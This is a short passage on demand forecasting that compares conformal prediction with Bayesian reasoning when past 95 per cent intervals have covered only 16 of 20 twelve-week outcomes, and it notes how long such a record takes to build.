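The methods disagree about what to do when a reliable record of past forecasts contradicts the model. Suppose 95 per cent posterior predictive intervals have contained only 16 of the last 20 twelve-week outcomes. Conformal prediction would widen the next interval to match that record. Dawid's argument implies that a Bayesian who still accepts the model cannot coherently do the same. Widening the interval seems safer for stock decisions, because correct intervals would contain 16 or fewer of the 20 outcomes less than 2 per cent of the time. But collecting 20 separate twelve-week outcomes takes more than four and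 a half years of weekly forecasts, and most products have no such record.
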